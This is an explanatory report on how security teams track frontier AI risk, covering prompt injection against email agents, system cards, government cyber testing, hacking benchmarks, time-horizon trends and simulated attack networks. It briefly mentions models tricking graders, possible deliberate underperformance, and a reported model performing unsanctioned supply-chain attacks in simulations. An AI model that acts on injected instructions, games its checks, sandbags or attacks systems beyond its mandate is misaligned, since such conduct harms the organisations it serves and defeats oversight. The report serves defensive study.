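# How security practitioners track fast-moving generative AI capabilities and risks

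## What security teams track, and who does the tracking

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or sound in response to a request. The systems that matter most to security teams run on large language models, which developers train on very large collections of text to predict the next word, and then train further to follow instructions. Practitioners call the most capable current general-purpose models frontier models. Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the parameters of their best models private and sell access. Others release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify the models. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) did this with its R1 model, under a licence that permits commercial use.

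A model becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a mailbox or a code repository, and lets it take a series of actions towards a goal. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is called a scaffold or harness. Developers add safeguards (refusal training, filters and monitoring) to stop a model from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model ignore its safeguards.

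In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, and an exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. A model that reads code well can find vulnerabilities both for people who repair them and for people who write exploits.

### Capability, exposure and misuse

A company of four hundred people might give its staff an email assistant that is an AI agent. It reads incoming mail, searches the shared documents, drafts replies and can send them. The head of security has to find out several things about AI that require different kinds of evidence.

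Capability is what a model can do. One capability question is whether somebody with a current frontier model could find a way into the company's network, and how much skill of their own they would still need. Studying the email assistant does not answer this question, which applies even if the company uses no AI. To gather evidence, evaluators give a model hacking tasks, or put it in a cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks), and record how far it gets. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model states that, given suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them, even in well-defended systems and without a human directing each step.

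Exposure covers the ways attackers could turn the company's own AI systems against it, and the ways those systems could fail without an attacker. The assistant reads mail from strangers, and a language model does not reliably distinguish the text it is meant to process from the instructions it is meant to follow. This makes prompt injection possible, in which a model follows instructions that someone has hidden in material it reads. Axios' *Blink and your AI security playbook is out of date* describes how a hidden instruction in what looks like a normal email or calendar invite could trick an agent into sending internal documents to an outsider. To learn whether this attack works on the assistant, someone has to try it with the permissions the assistant really has. This is part of red teaming, in which testers act as attackers or as users who trigger failures by accident.

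A developer's test results cover only part of the risk from prompt injection. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a reason to prefer the newer model. But the damage from a successful injection depends on which folders the assistant can open and whether it can send mail without a person's approval. John Flynn, vice president of security at Google DeepMind, told Axios that prompt injection is new but much of this work is familiar, because security teams have long had to decide which data a program may access and how secure its logins are.

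Misuse is what attackers do with AI. Teams tracking it want to know whether criminals are sending their staff fraudulent emails written by a model, or whether anyone has tried a hidden instruction on a similar company. Their evidence comes from incident records and threat intelligence, which is information about real attackers' aims and methods drawn from observed activity. Misuse can lag behind capability, since attackers may not bother with an attack that a model could carry out. It can also do harm when capability is modest. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, sees the largest effects in email content and social engineering (manipulating people), and writing a persuasive email doesn't take a frontier model.

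The company would act differently on each kind of finding. Strong capability results are a reason to repair vulnerabilities faster and rehearse recovery from a break-in. A successful injection is a reason to stop the assistant from sending mail unsupervised, whatever the latest benchmark scores are. Evidence of misuse mainly helps set priorities, since a team with limited staff can start with the attacks that similar companies are already suffering.

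### Who can see what

Inside a company, the security team does the tracking, usually under a chief information security officer (CISO). This team can see which AI tools the staff use, what permissions each agent holds and what the logs record, and nobody outside can. Research by the security firm Palo Alto Networks, which Axios reported in 2025, found that companies used an average of 66 generative AI tools. In about 14% of data-loss incidents so far that year, employees had accidentally shared sensitive company information with an outside AI tool. These incidents involved no attacker and would show up only in the company's own records.

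A CISO has far less information for judging the models themselves, and plans go out of date quickly. Kyle Hanslovan, who runs the security company Huntress, told Axios that his firm makes decisions about AI only six weeks ahead, and that even that is probably too long. An executive at the venture firm NightDragon thought the firm's own framework from mid-2023 likely needed revision. Both work for businesses that sell security or invest in it, and two people's remarks can illustrate a mood in the industry but do not measure it.

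Developers' red teams have access to a model before anyone else, and in forms that customers never get. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains that the company takes "snapshots" of a model at various points in training and also keeps a "helpful only" version without safeguards, which lets testers measure what the model can do when it does not refuse. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted the flags for misbehaviour. It also monitors how the model uses tools when customers run it, so it can notice patterns across many customers that no single customer could. However, a developer does not see what happens afterwards on a victim's network, and it cannot observe an open-weight model running on somebody else's machine.

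The main public product of this work is the system card, the test report that a developer publishes with a model. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview is about 245 pages long and covers chemical and biological weapons, hacking skill, resistance to prompt injection, general capabilities, and alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends). A system card is usually the most detailed account of a new model available to outsiders. Its weakness is that the company selling the model chooses the tests and writes up the results.

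Outside testers partly offset this. For GPT-4, OpenAI brought in more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security to attack the model. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to external groups, including government organisations, and included their results in its overall risk assessment.

Three government bodies come up often in this field. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is its nearest counterpart. The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises British organisations on cyber defence.

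AISI's advantage is access to the models of competing companies. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how AISI tested the model before OpenAI released it, with its cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking activity, switched off. An ordinary customer cannot run such a test. AISI's published list of evaluations includes models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The British and American institutes had already tested models together in late 2024, when both were called AI Safety Institutes. AISI describes its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so what it sees before a release depends on what the companies choose to show it.

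The NCSC advises organisations on what AISI's test results mean for their own networks. On 1 December 2026, AISI published GPT-6.2 Astra's results on its hardest cyber range, a simulated network. A day later, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported the NCSC's message that organisations must reassess their resilience now. But neither body can inspect the email assistant of a particular medium-sized company.

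Threat-intelligence groups study past and ongoing attacks by examining malicious software, fraudulent emails and traces left on victims' machines. Unlike benchmark results, this evidence comes from real attackers, but AI use leaves few marks on it. Cisco Talos lists the common uses as fixing errors in code, writing functions, drafting phishing emails and gathering information about a target, and adds that the results rarely look AI-generated. Most of the benefit to the attacker can't be determined from finished malware. Talos judges that only the companies that operate public models can watch attackers using them, and that even their view is limited.

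A model's developer may see an attacker's requests but never learn who the victim was, while an investigator at the victim's office sees the damage but cannot tell that the attacker used a model. When the attacker runs an open-weight model privately, no one else can see the requests. Counts of AI misuse are therefore better read as minimums.

### Why speed makes measurement difficult

The releases that did most to change what security teams worry about came at these dates:

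- ChatGPT: 30 November 2022
- GPT-4: 14 March 2023
- DeepSeek R1: 20 January 2025
- Claude Mythos Preview: 7 April 2026
- GPT-5.5: 23 April 2026
- GPT-6 Astra: 3 September 2026
- GPT-6.2 Astra: 17 November 2026

Anyone asking when attackers could first have used a model needs the date of general access, which may differ from the release date. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and when the company announced the model in April, it gave access only to selected partners, so the April date does not mark general access. GPT-5.5 reached developers through OpenAI's API a day after its launch, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

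New models also replace old ones quickly. Goldman (2026) noted in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* that GPT-5.5 came six weeks after GPT-5.4. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), came just under eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. A company that tests its email assistant in September may be running it on a different model by December.

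Testing more often would help with that, but results can still mislead because the model behind a name can change. When GPT-4 came out, the name "gpt-4" in OpenAI's programming interface pointed to whichever version the company currently recommended. Developers who wanted a fixed version had to ask for "gpt-4-0314", which OpenAI committed to supporting for only three months. Two testers could both report results for "GPT-4" after testing different models. Something similar happened around the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that early testers complained of unproductive loops and tasks that ended too soon, and that OpenAI believed some of them had missed last-minute improvements.

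Test reports also change after publication. OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A security team relying on a saved copy of the first version would have missed this warning.

Whether the safeguards were on also matters. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and AISI cautions that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment. Such tests can indicate what a model could do for an attacker who got past the safeguards, but not how hard it would be to get past them.

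The scaffold can raise or lower a score. AISI points out that a pass rate does not show whether better tools or prompts would let the same model solve more tasks. A bug in the test software can also make a capable model look weak. When several countries' institutes jointly tested agents in 2025, AISI and its partners studied the testing methods more than the scores, because earlier exercises had shown that small changes in method can greatly affect results.

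Test results also depend on the computing budget. Most tests stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising this limit changed the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve and the apparent speed of progress. Success rates across seven benchmarks rose by up to 25 percent, according to The Decoder, with particularly large gains in cybersecurity and software development. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security-testing company Irregular, also found that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

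In the seven-benchmark study, newer models also gained more from a larger token budget than older ones did, so apparent progress depends on the budget. As an invented example, suppose an old model solves 40% of a set of tasks within one million tokens and a new model solves 50%. With ten million tokens, the old model reaches 45% and the new one 70%. The same two models are therefore 10 points apart under the low cap and 25 under the high one, although both tests are sound. A team that relied on the low-cap test would think it had more time than it does. Time horizons, which express capability as the length of task a model can finish, depend on the budget in the same way.

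The AI researcher Noam Brown argued in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, that single-number benchmarks obscure trends in both capability and safety. He has proposed replacing the single score with a curve of performance against computing budget. A curve would cost more to produce because it requires expensive runs, but it would let a security team look up the score at the budget its likely attackers can afford, which is much larger for a state agency than for a small criminal group.

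## Benchmarks of hacking skill and the time-horizon measure

A cyber benchmark is a fixed set of hacking tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Each task is a package, usually a container image (a file that holds a small computer system with its software already installed), so every model starts from the same position. The package includes a target, a short brief and a success condition that a program can check without relying on the model's account of what it did. A program called a scaffold passes the model's commands to the container and sends back the output. The run ends when the model succeeds, stops trying or uses up its budget.

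Language models generate text partly at random, so a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Evaluators therefore run each task several times and either report the average success rate or count a task as solved if any attempt worked. A hypothetical model with a 30% chance of solving each task on each attempt would average about 30% over three attempts, but score 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, under a best-of-three rule. The best-of-three score is closer to the success rate of an attacker who can retry in private, while the average is better suited to attacks that must work the first time because a failure would alert the victim.

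### From contest puzzles to real software

The simplest success condition is a secret string of text. In capture-the-flag contests, where human hackers train and compete, the organisers hide a "flag" in a deliberately vulnerable system, and contestants submit it to prove that they got in. Early AI benchmarks reused these puzzles. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists two of them, NYU CTF Bench with 200 tasks and Cybench with 40. The results are easy to mark and hard to dispute, but the settings are idealised. Each puzzle is designed to have a solution, while a real codebase can have millions of lines and may contain no vulnerabilities worth finding.

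Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, CyberGym, from 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had found them by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs until something breaks. In the main version of the test, the agent receives a written description of a flaw and the unpatched source code, and has to produce a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw. The marking program runs this input on the unpatched and patched versions of the software, and the agent passes if only the unpatched version crashes. Both versions contain sanitizers, checks that a compiler inserts to stop the program with an error report when it misuses memory.

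Other versions of the test give the agent less or more information. At the lowest level, it gets only the code and has to find any flaw it can. At the highest, it also gets the fix, like an attacker who studies a newly published fix before many users have installed it. Wang and colleagues cite research in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report.

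The best combinations of model and scaffold in the 2025 paper solved about 20% of the tasks. GPT-5's score rose from 7.7% to 22.0% when the testers switched on its "thinking" mode. By November 2026, *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) had recorded a pass rate of 85.3% for GLM-5.3, a Chinese model.

Ding and Wu also checked whether the passes triggered the intended flaws. A pass shows that the two versions of a program behave differently, but it does not identify the flaw responsible. In one task, the intended flaw was in the code that HarfBuzz, a text-layout library, uses to read a certain font table. GLM-5.3's input triggered a missing check in a different part of the library, and it passed because the newer version also fixed that flaw. Of the model's 1,286 passes, Ding and Wu judged that 89 triggered the wrong flaw and 10 lacked sufficient evidence. Without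 these, the score falls to 78.8%.

Errors in the tasks can also lower a model's score. Ding and Wu found inconsistent materials in 338 tasks, or 22.4% of the benchmark. In 205 of these, the supposedly repaired version still contained a flaw that fitted the description, so a model could do what the brief required, crash both versions and be marked as failing. Language models did most of this classification, and experts settled disagreements about the task materials. Ding and Wu say the judgements about which flaw an input triggered need independent validation.

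A correction of six or seven points barely changes the overall trend, since scores rose from about 20% to about 80% between 2025 and late 2026. It matters more when comparing two strong models. If a model can fail faulty tasks even when it does everything right, scores will cluster somewhere below 100%, and a three-point gap between two leading models may come from those tasks.

CyberGym is also narrow. It covers memory errors, mainly in C and C++ programs, so its scores are little help in judging how well agents exploit weak passwords or badly configured cloud accounts. The skill it measures does carry over to work outside the test, however. During the project, Wang and colleagues' agents found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software and 18 incomplete past fixes.

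Newer benchmarks also test the steps before and after triggering a crash. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) has 920 tasks in which an agent must find a flaw, trigger it and then write the fix. *ExploitGym* (2026) has 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a real vulnerability into a working attack.

### How far a model gets towards a working exploit

A crash may do no more than close a browser tab. To break in, an attacker has to turn the error into control of the machine. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets towards that control. It uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly code in Chrome, with all of its normal defences switched on. Sixteen checks mark the stages from reaching the flawed code to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program they like inside the target.

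To test whether a model has built a way to read memory, the marking program writes a random number at some address and checks whether the model's code returns it. To test code execution, it requires the model's code to rename the engine's main thread to a random string, which ordinary JavaScript cannot do. It repeats each check three times with new values, so a model cannot pass by reusing an address that worked once.

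Lee and Brumley gave each model three runs per vulnerability and counted a stage as reached if any run reached it. Each run could last up to 300 turns, each consisting of one round of reasoning and one tool call. They didn't cap cost or time because prices and server speeds differ between companies for reasons unrelated to skill. A turn limit doesn't treat models perfectly equally either, since some wrote about three times as much per turn as others.

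The table gives the number of vulnerabilities, out of 41, on which four of the models reached each stage.

| Stage | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Trigger the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 16 |
| Control memory inside V8's sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 0 |
| Get at memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
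| Redirect the program's execution | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run code of the attacker's choice | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sandbox in the table is a boundary meant to contain damage when something goes wrong in the engine. If a crash counted as success, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would be 10 vulnerabilities apart and both would look capable. The later stages separate them much more clearly. Mythos Preview also cost more, averaging $204 per run against $51 for GPT-5.5. Lee and Brumley accessed Mythos Preview through an agreement with Anthropic.

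Lee and Brumley also changed the scaffold. When GPT-5.5 worked through Codex, OpenAI's own command-line tool, it achieved code execution on one vulnerability, which it never did under the common test software, and the average cost fell to $10 per run. A scaffold change that helps one company's model can hinder another's. Automatic reminders to submit partial work raised the number of vulnerabilities on which GPT-5.5 controlled memory inside the sandbox from 13 to 22, but cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's number from 16 to 8, though the Gemini runs also had more connection failures.

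In every run, the model received the published fix along with the vulnerable code. The results therefore apply most directly to the days or weeks between the release of a fix and its installation. They are weaker evidence about whether a model could find and exploit an unknown flaw in V8.

### The July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench when they jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published the results on 23 July 2026, a week after the model came out and while Moonshot was still preparing to release its weights. CAISI (2026) reports a score of 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2, which was the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June. The top US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

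The score gives credit for the early stages, so a model can get 32% without finishing an exploit. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the most capable models did so on 20 on average. For a company worried about criminals running Kimi K3 on their own machines, that failure is more informative than the 32% score. The institutes also tested the model in a simulated attack on a company network, where it again trailed the leading US models.

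The two institutes had switched off the safeguards on the US models to measure their full ability, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits. The scores therefore compare underlying skill. The gap might be smaller for somebody using the public versions, because the US companies' filters block some of this work.

CAISI also places models on a common scale that combines several benchmarks. The method draws on item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates together. Each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance of success to about 91%. Most models' positions on the scale come from tests in several areas of hacking, but Kimi K3's comes from ExploitBench alone because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what the institutes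 could run. They gave its position a wider margin of error.

### The time horizon

A percentage score means little outside its own benchmark, and it stops rising once models solve nearly every task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead measures tasks by how long they take humans. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR defined the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

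METR first measures how long tasks take people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software, machine learning and security, gives them the same instructions as the model, and times them. The task length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. When a task lacks reliable human times, METR uses estimates or times from quality checks.

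METR then runs the model six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the marking program instead of doing the work, and rescore them where necessary. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h₅₀ − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h₅₀ is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h₅₀, the two logarithms cancel and P is 1/(1 + 1), or one half, as the definition requires. To find the 80% horizon, set P to 0.8 and solve for t:

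- 1 + exp(−b(log₂ h₅₀ − log₂ t)) = 1/0.8 = 1.25
- exp(−b(log₂ h₅₀ − log₂ t)) = 0.25
- b(log₂ h₅₀ − log₂ t) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386
- log₂ t = log₂ h₅₀ − 1.386/b
- t = h₅₀ × 2^(−1.386/b)

The formula is easier to follow in terms of odds. Each doubling of the task length multiplies the odds of success by exp(−b). With b at about 0.693, every doubling halves the odds. A hypothetical model with that slope and a 50% horizon of two hours would perform like this:

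| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

Its 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. The formula gives the same answer because 1.386/0.693 is 2, which means two halvings. A steeper curve would bring the two horizons closer together. If b stays the same from one model to the next, the ratio between the horizons is constant, and both double at the same rate.

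Someone planning defences might prefer a 99% horizon, which would be about 73 seconds for this hypothetical model. METR doesn't publish one because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take humans, not how long the model works. METR says agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A 50% horizon describes success across many tasks, not the odds on each one, so an attacker would look for tasks the model completes reliably. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took humans between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

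### Doubling times and AISI's cyber estimates

If a horizon doubles every d months, then after m months it has grown from its starting value h₀ to h₀ × 2^(m/d). Researchers usually estimate d by fitting this curve to the horizons of the strongest models available at successive dates. Because the growth compounds, small differences in d soon lead to large differences in the horizon.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies the method to hacking and concentrates on the 80% horizon. In its example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. Starting from 16 minutes, 12 months of growth gives:

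- 16 × 2^(12/8), or about 45 minutes, with a doubling time of 8 months
- 16 × 2^(12/4.7), or about 94 minutes, with a doubling time of 4.7 months

This is arithmetic, not a forecast by AISI, but the two doubling times are AISI's own estimates, made three months apart. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. Extending the calculation to a second year gives a time horizon of roughly two hours at the slower rate and nine at the faster one.

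Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. It had also received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which performed better than the one it first tested.

The estimates come from AISI's narrow cyber suite, a set of self-contained tasks that test skills such as web exploitation and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). AISI sorts the tasks into four difficulty levels. It timed human experts on more than a third of them and used experts' estimated times for the rest. The models had a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

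AISI deliberately set that limit low. Its simulated-network tests allow up to 100 million tokens, 40 times as many. AISI acknowledges that results under the limit understate what models can do, but without it, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. Keeping the limit constant makes it possible to compare models over time.

Only six tasks in the suite take a human eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the cap. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt with the cap, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed it.

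If a model solves every task, its time horizon cannot be estimated precisely, because the logistic curve needs failures to show where the success rate begins to fall. The longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours, so a model with a perfect score would get the same results whether its horizon was 20 hours or 200. The suite can still put a lower bound on such a model's ability, but an upper bound would require longer tasks.

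The earlier trend is based on few models, although no single one determines it. When AISI left out any one of them, the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is a useful check on the growth before Mythos Preview, but it can't show what happened afterwards.

### METR's software trend

METR's tasks are broader than AISI's, covering software engineering, machine learning and some cybersecurity, so a similar trend on METR's tasks is partly independent evidence. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For the period since late 2024, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% results, close to its own 4.7 months for hacking. Including Mythos Preview shortened it to 4 months.

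METR's tasks also became too easy to measure the most capable models precisely. In January 2026 METR (2026) introduced a revised set of tasks and said it was working on ways to measure more capable models. A few weeks later it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, attributed the wide interval to a nearly saturated benchmark, but still concluded from the result that the forecast she had made in January for the year was much too low. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

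Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the enlarged task set includes much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal adds that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow about tenfold in a year, compared with nearly sixfold at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months. The 3.6-month figure is for METR's mix of tasks, so hacking skill could be growing faster or slower.

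Both organisations assume that a task gets steadily harder for a model with each doubling of the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If AISI's tasks behave in the same way, part of the growth in the 16-minute example would require little improvement in ability.

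Errors in the human timings affect the horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that a plausible systematic error in those timings could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is because multiplying all the task lengths by the same number shifts the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, for example if METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people, but ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data.

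Time horizons are harder to apply to real work. METR's tasks are well specified and a program can usually score them, and METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Those figures describe research work at two companies, and the gap may be smaller for hacking because an attacker can often tell at once whether an exploit has worked. But a real intrusion also involves unfamiliar systems and people trying to stop it.

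For a security team, the doubling time is more dependable than the time horizon itself, and it supports a plan to review defences every few months. A horizon of a given number of hours is poor evidence that an attack of that length is now possible, or that a longer one is not yet possible.

### From scores to capability thresholds

AI developers use the same tests to decide what protection a model needs before release. Their safety frameworks define capability levels in advance and the measures each one requires. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two levels for cybersecurity. "High" covered a model that removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. "Critical" covered a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help. A High model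 needed safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needed them during development.

These definitions describe attacks but include no passing score, so the developer picks tests that a dangerous model should pass, runs them, and argues in the system card that the results put the model above or below the threshold. Wang and colleagues note that the system cards of Claude, Kimi and GLM models have all included CyberGym.

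The argument works best when the model's score is low. Reproducing a known flaw from a description is easier than finding an unknown one and building an attack on it, so a model that can't do the first is unlikely to manage the second. The developer can then rule out the danger with some confidence.

That conclusion depends on testing the model at full strength, with its safeguards off, a suitable scaffold, a generous budget and several attempts. For example, if Lee and Brumley had used only their common test software, they would have reported that GPT-5.5 never achieved code execution, but it did when run in Codex. A developer should also look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, because a low score would then offer no reassurance.

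Kimi K3 did not achieve code execution on any of the 41 ExploitBench vulnerabilities. If those were a random sample of similar flaws, the result would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, at the 95% confidence level. That rate might be enough for a criminal group with many targets. Because Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, other people can also retrain it or build better tools around it, so the July result describes only the model as Moonshot supplied it.

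A saturated test cannot rule out higher levels of skill. A model that solves all six of AISI's longest tasks may be just good enough to solve them, or it may be able to break into a bank. Solving them also does not prove that the model has crossed a threshold, because the tasks cover only some of the skills that a real attack requires.

The developer then has to find harder tests, rely on the judgement of experts who have worked with the model, or treat the threshold as crossed and add safeguards. The last option is the cautious one, but it can hinder defenders, because their legitimate work looks much like an attacker's and can set off the same filters.

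Harder tests stay useful only briefly at current rates of progress. If an institute writes new tasks up to four times as long as the best model's current horizon, the horizon will reach the longest of them after two doublings, or about nine months at AISI's February rate and about seven at METR's latest. Long tasks are also slow to write and expensive to time, since each human attempt can take an expert days. AISI is putting part of its effort into new simulated networks with active defences, where a model has to combine many skills and avoid detection.

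## Attack tests on simulated company networks

Each task in AISI's narrow suite is self-contained and has a set target. But an attacker inside a company's network has to work out which machines exist, decide where to go next and use what they find on one machine to get into another. A cyber range tests that whole sequence. Experts build a small network of virtual computers, give the model a starting point and a final goal, and leave it to work out the steps in between.

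### What a range adds to single tasks

AISI began with public capture-the-flag puzzles. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that these were too simple and unrealistic to judge advanced systems, and hardly represented the monitoring a real attacker has to evade. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes another weakness of single tasks. Models often write code or analyse a network well, but fail when they have to sequence such tasks, follow a branching plan or fix their own errors.

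Recovering from errors can greatly raise a model's chance of completing a long attack, because modest gains in reliability at each step compound. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of individual steps and any failure ends the attack. It would complete a 32-step attack 0.9³² of the time, or about 3%. If it notices each failure and can retry the step once, its success rate per step rises to 99%, and it completes the attack 0.99³² of the time, or about 72%. Real attacks are less simple, since their steps are not independent and a blocked attacker may find another route.

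Results on single tasks are a poor guide to results on simulated networks. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level single tasks but finished a simulated attack on a company network in only 3 of 10 runs.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

That simulated attack was The Last Ones, which has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The network has four subnets (separate sections) and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The model starts with access to the network, there are no defenders or defensive tools, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms.

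AISI records how many of the 32 steps each run completes, which helps compare models that never finish. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22. Three of Mythos Preview's ten runs completed all 32 steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, add that the model got no feedback on partial progress, only on whether it had finished.

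AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. It also lacks defences. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so its failure to complete the range revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. AISI reported that a newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

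The harder ranges have working defences. One of them, Doing Life, is a small corporate network that follows baseline security guidance. Its defences include real-time antivirus on every machine, the removal of weaker login methods and cryptographic protection for network traffic (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*). Doing Life Advanced is a more difficult version.

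Zero Energy, the hardest range, simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) describes three separately managed groups of Windows systems (corporate, management and research). The protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection software, which watches each machine for malicious activity.

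AISI had planted a weak route for the model to find in each of its earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy, so it could not be sure beforehand that any model would get through. A run succeeds if the model obtains the credential of the research domain's main administrator account. The models received only that objective.

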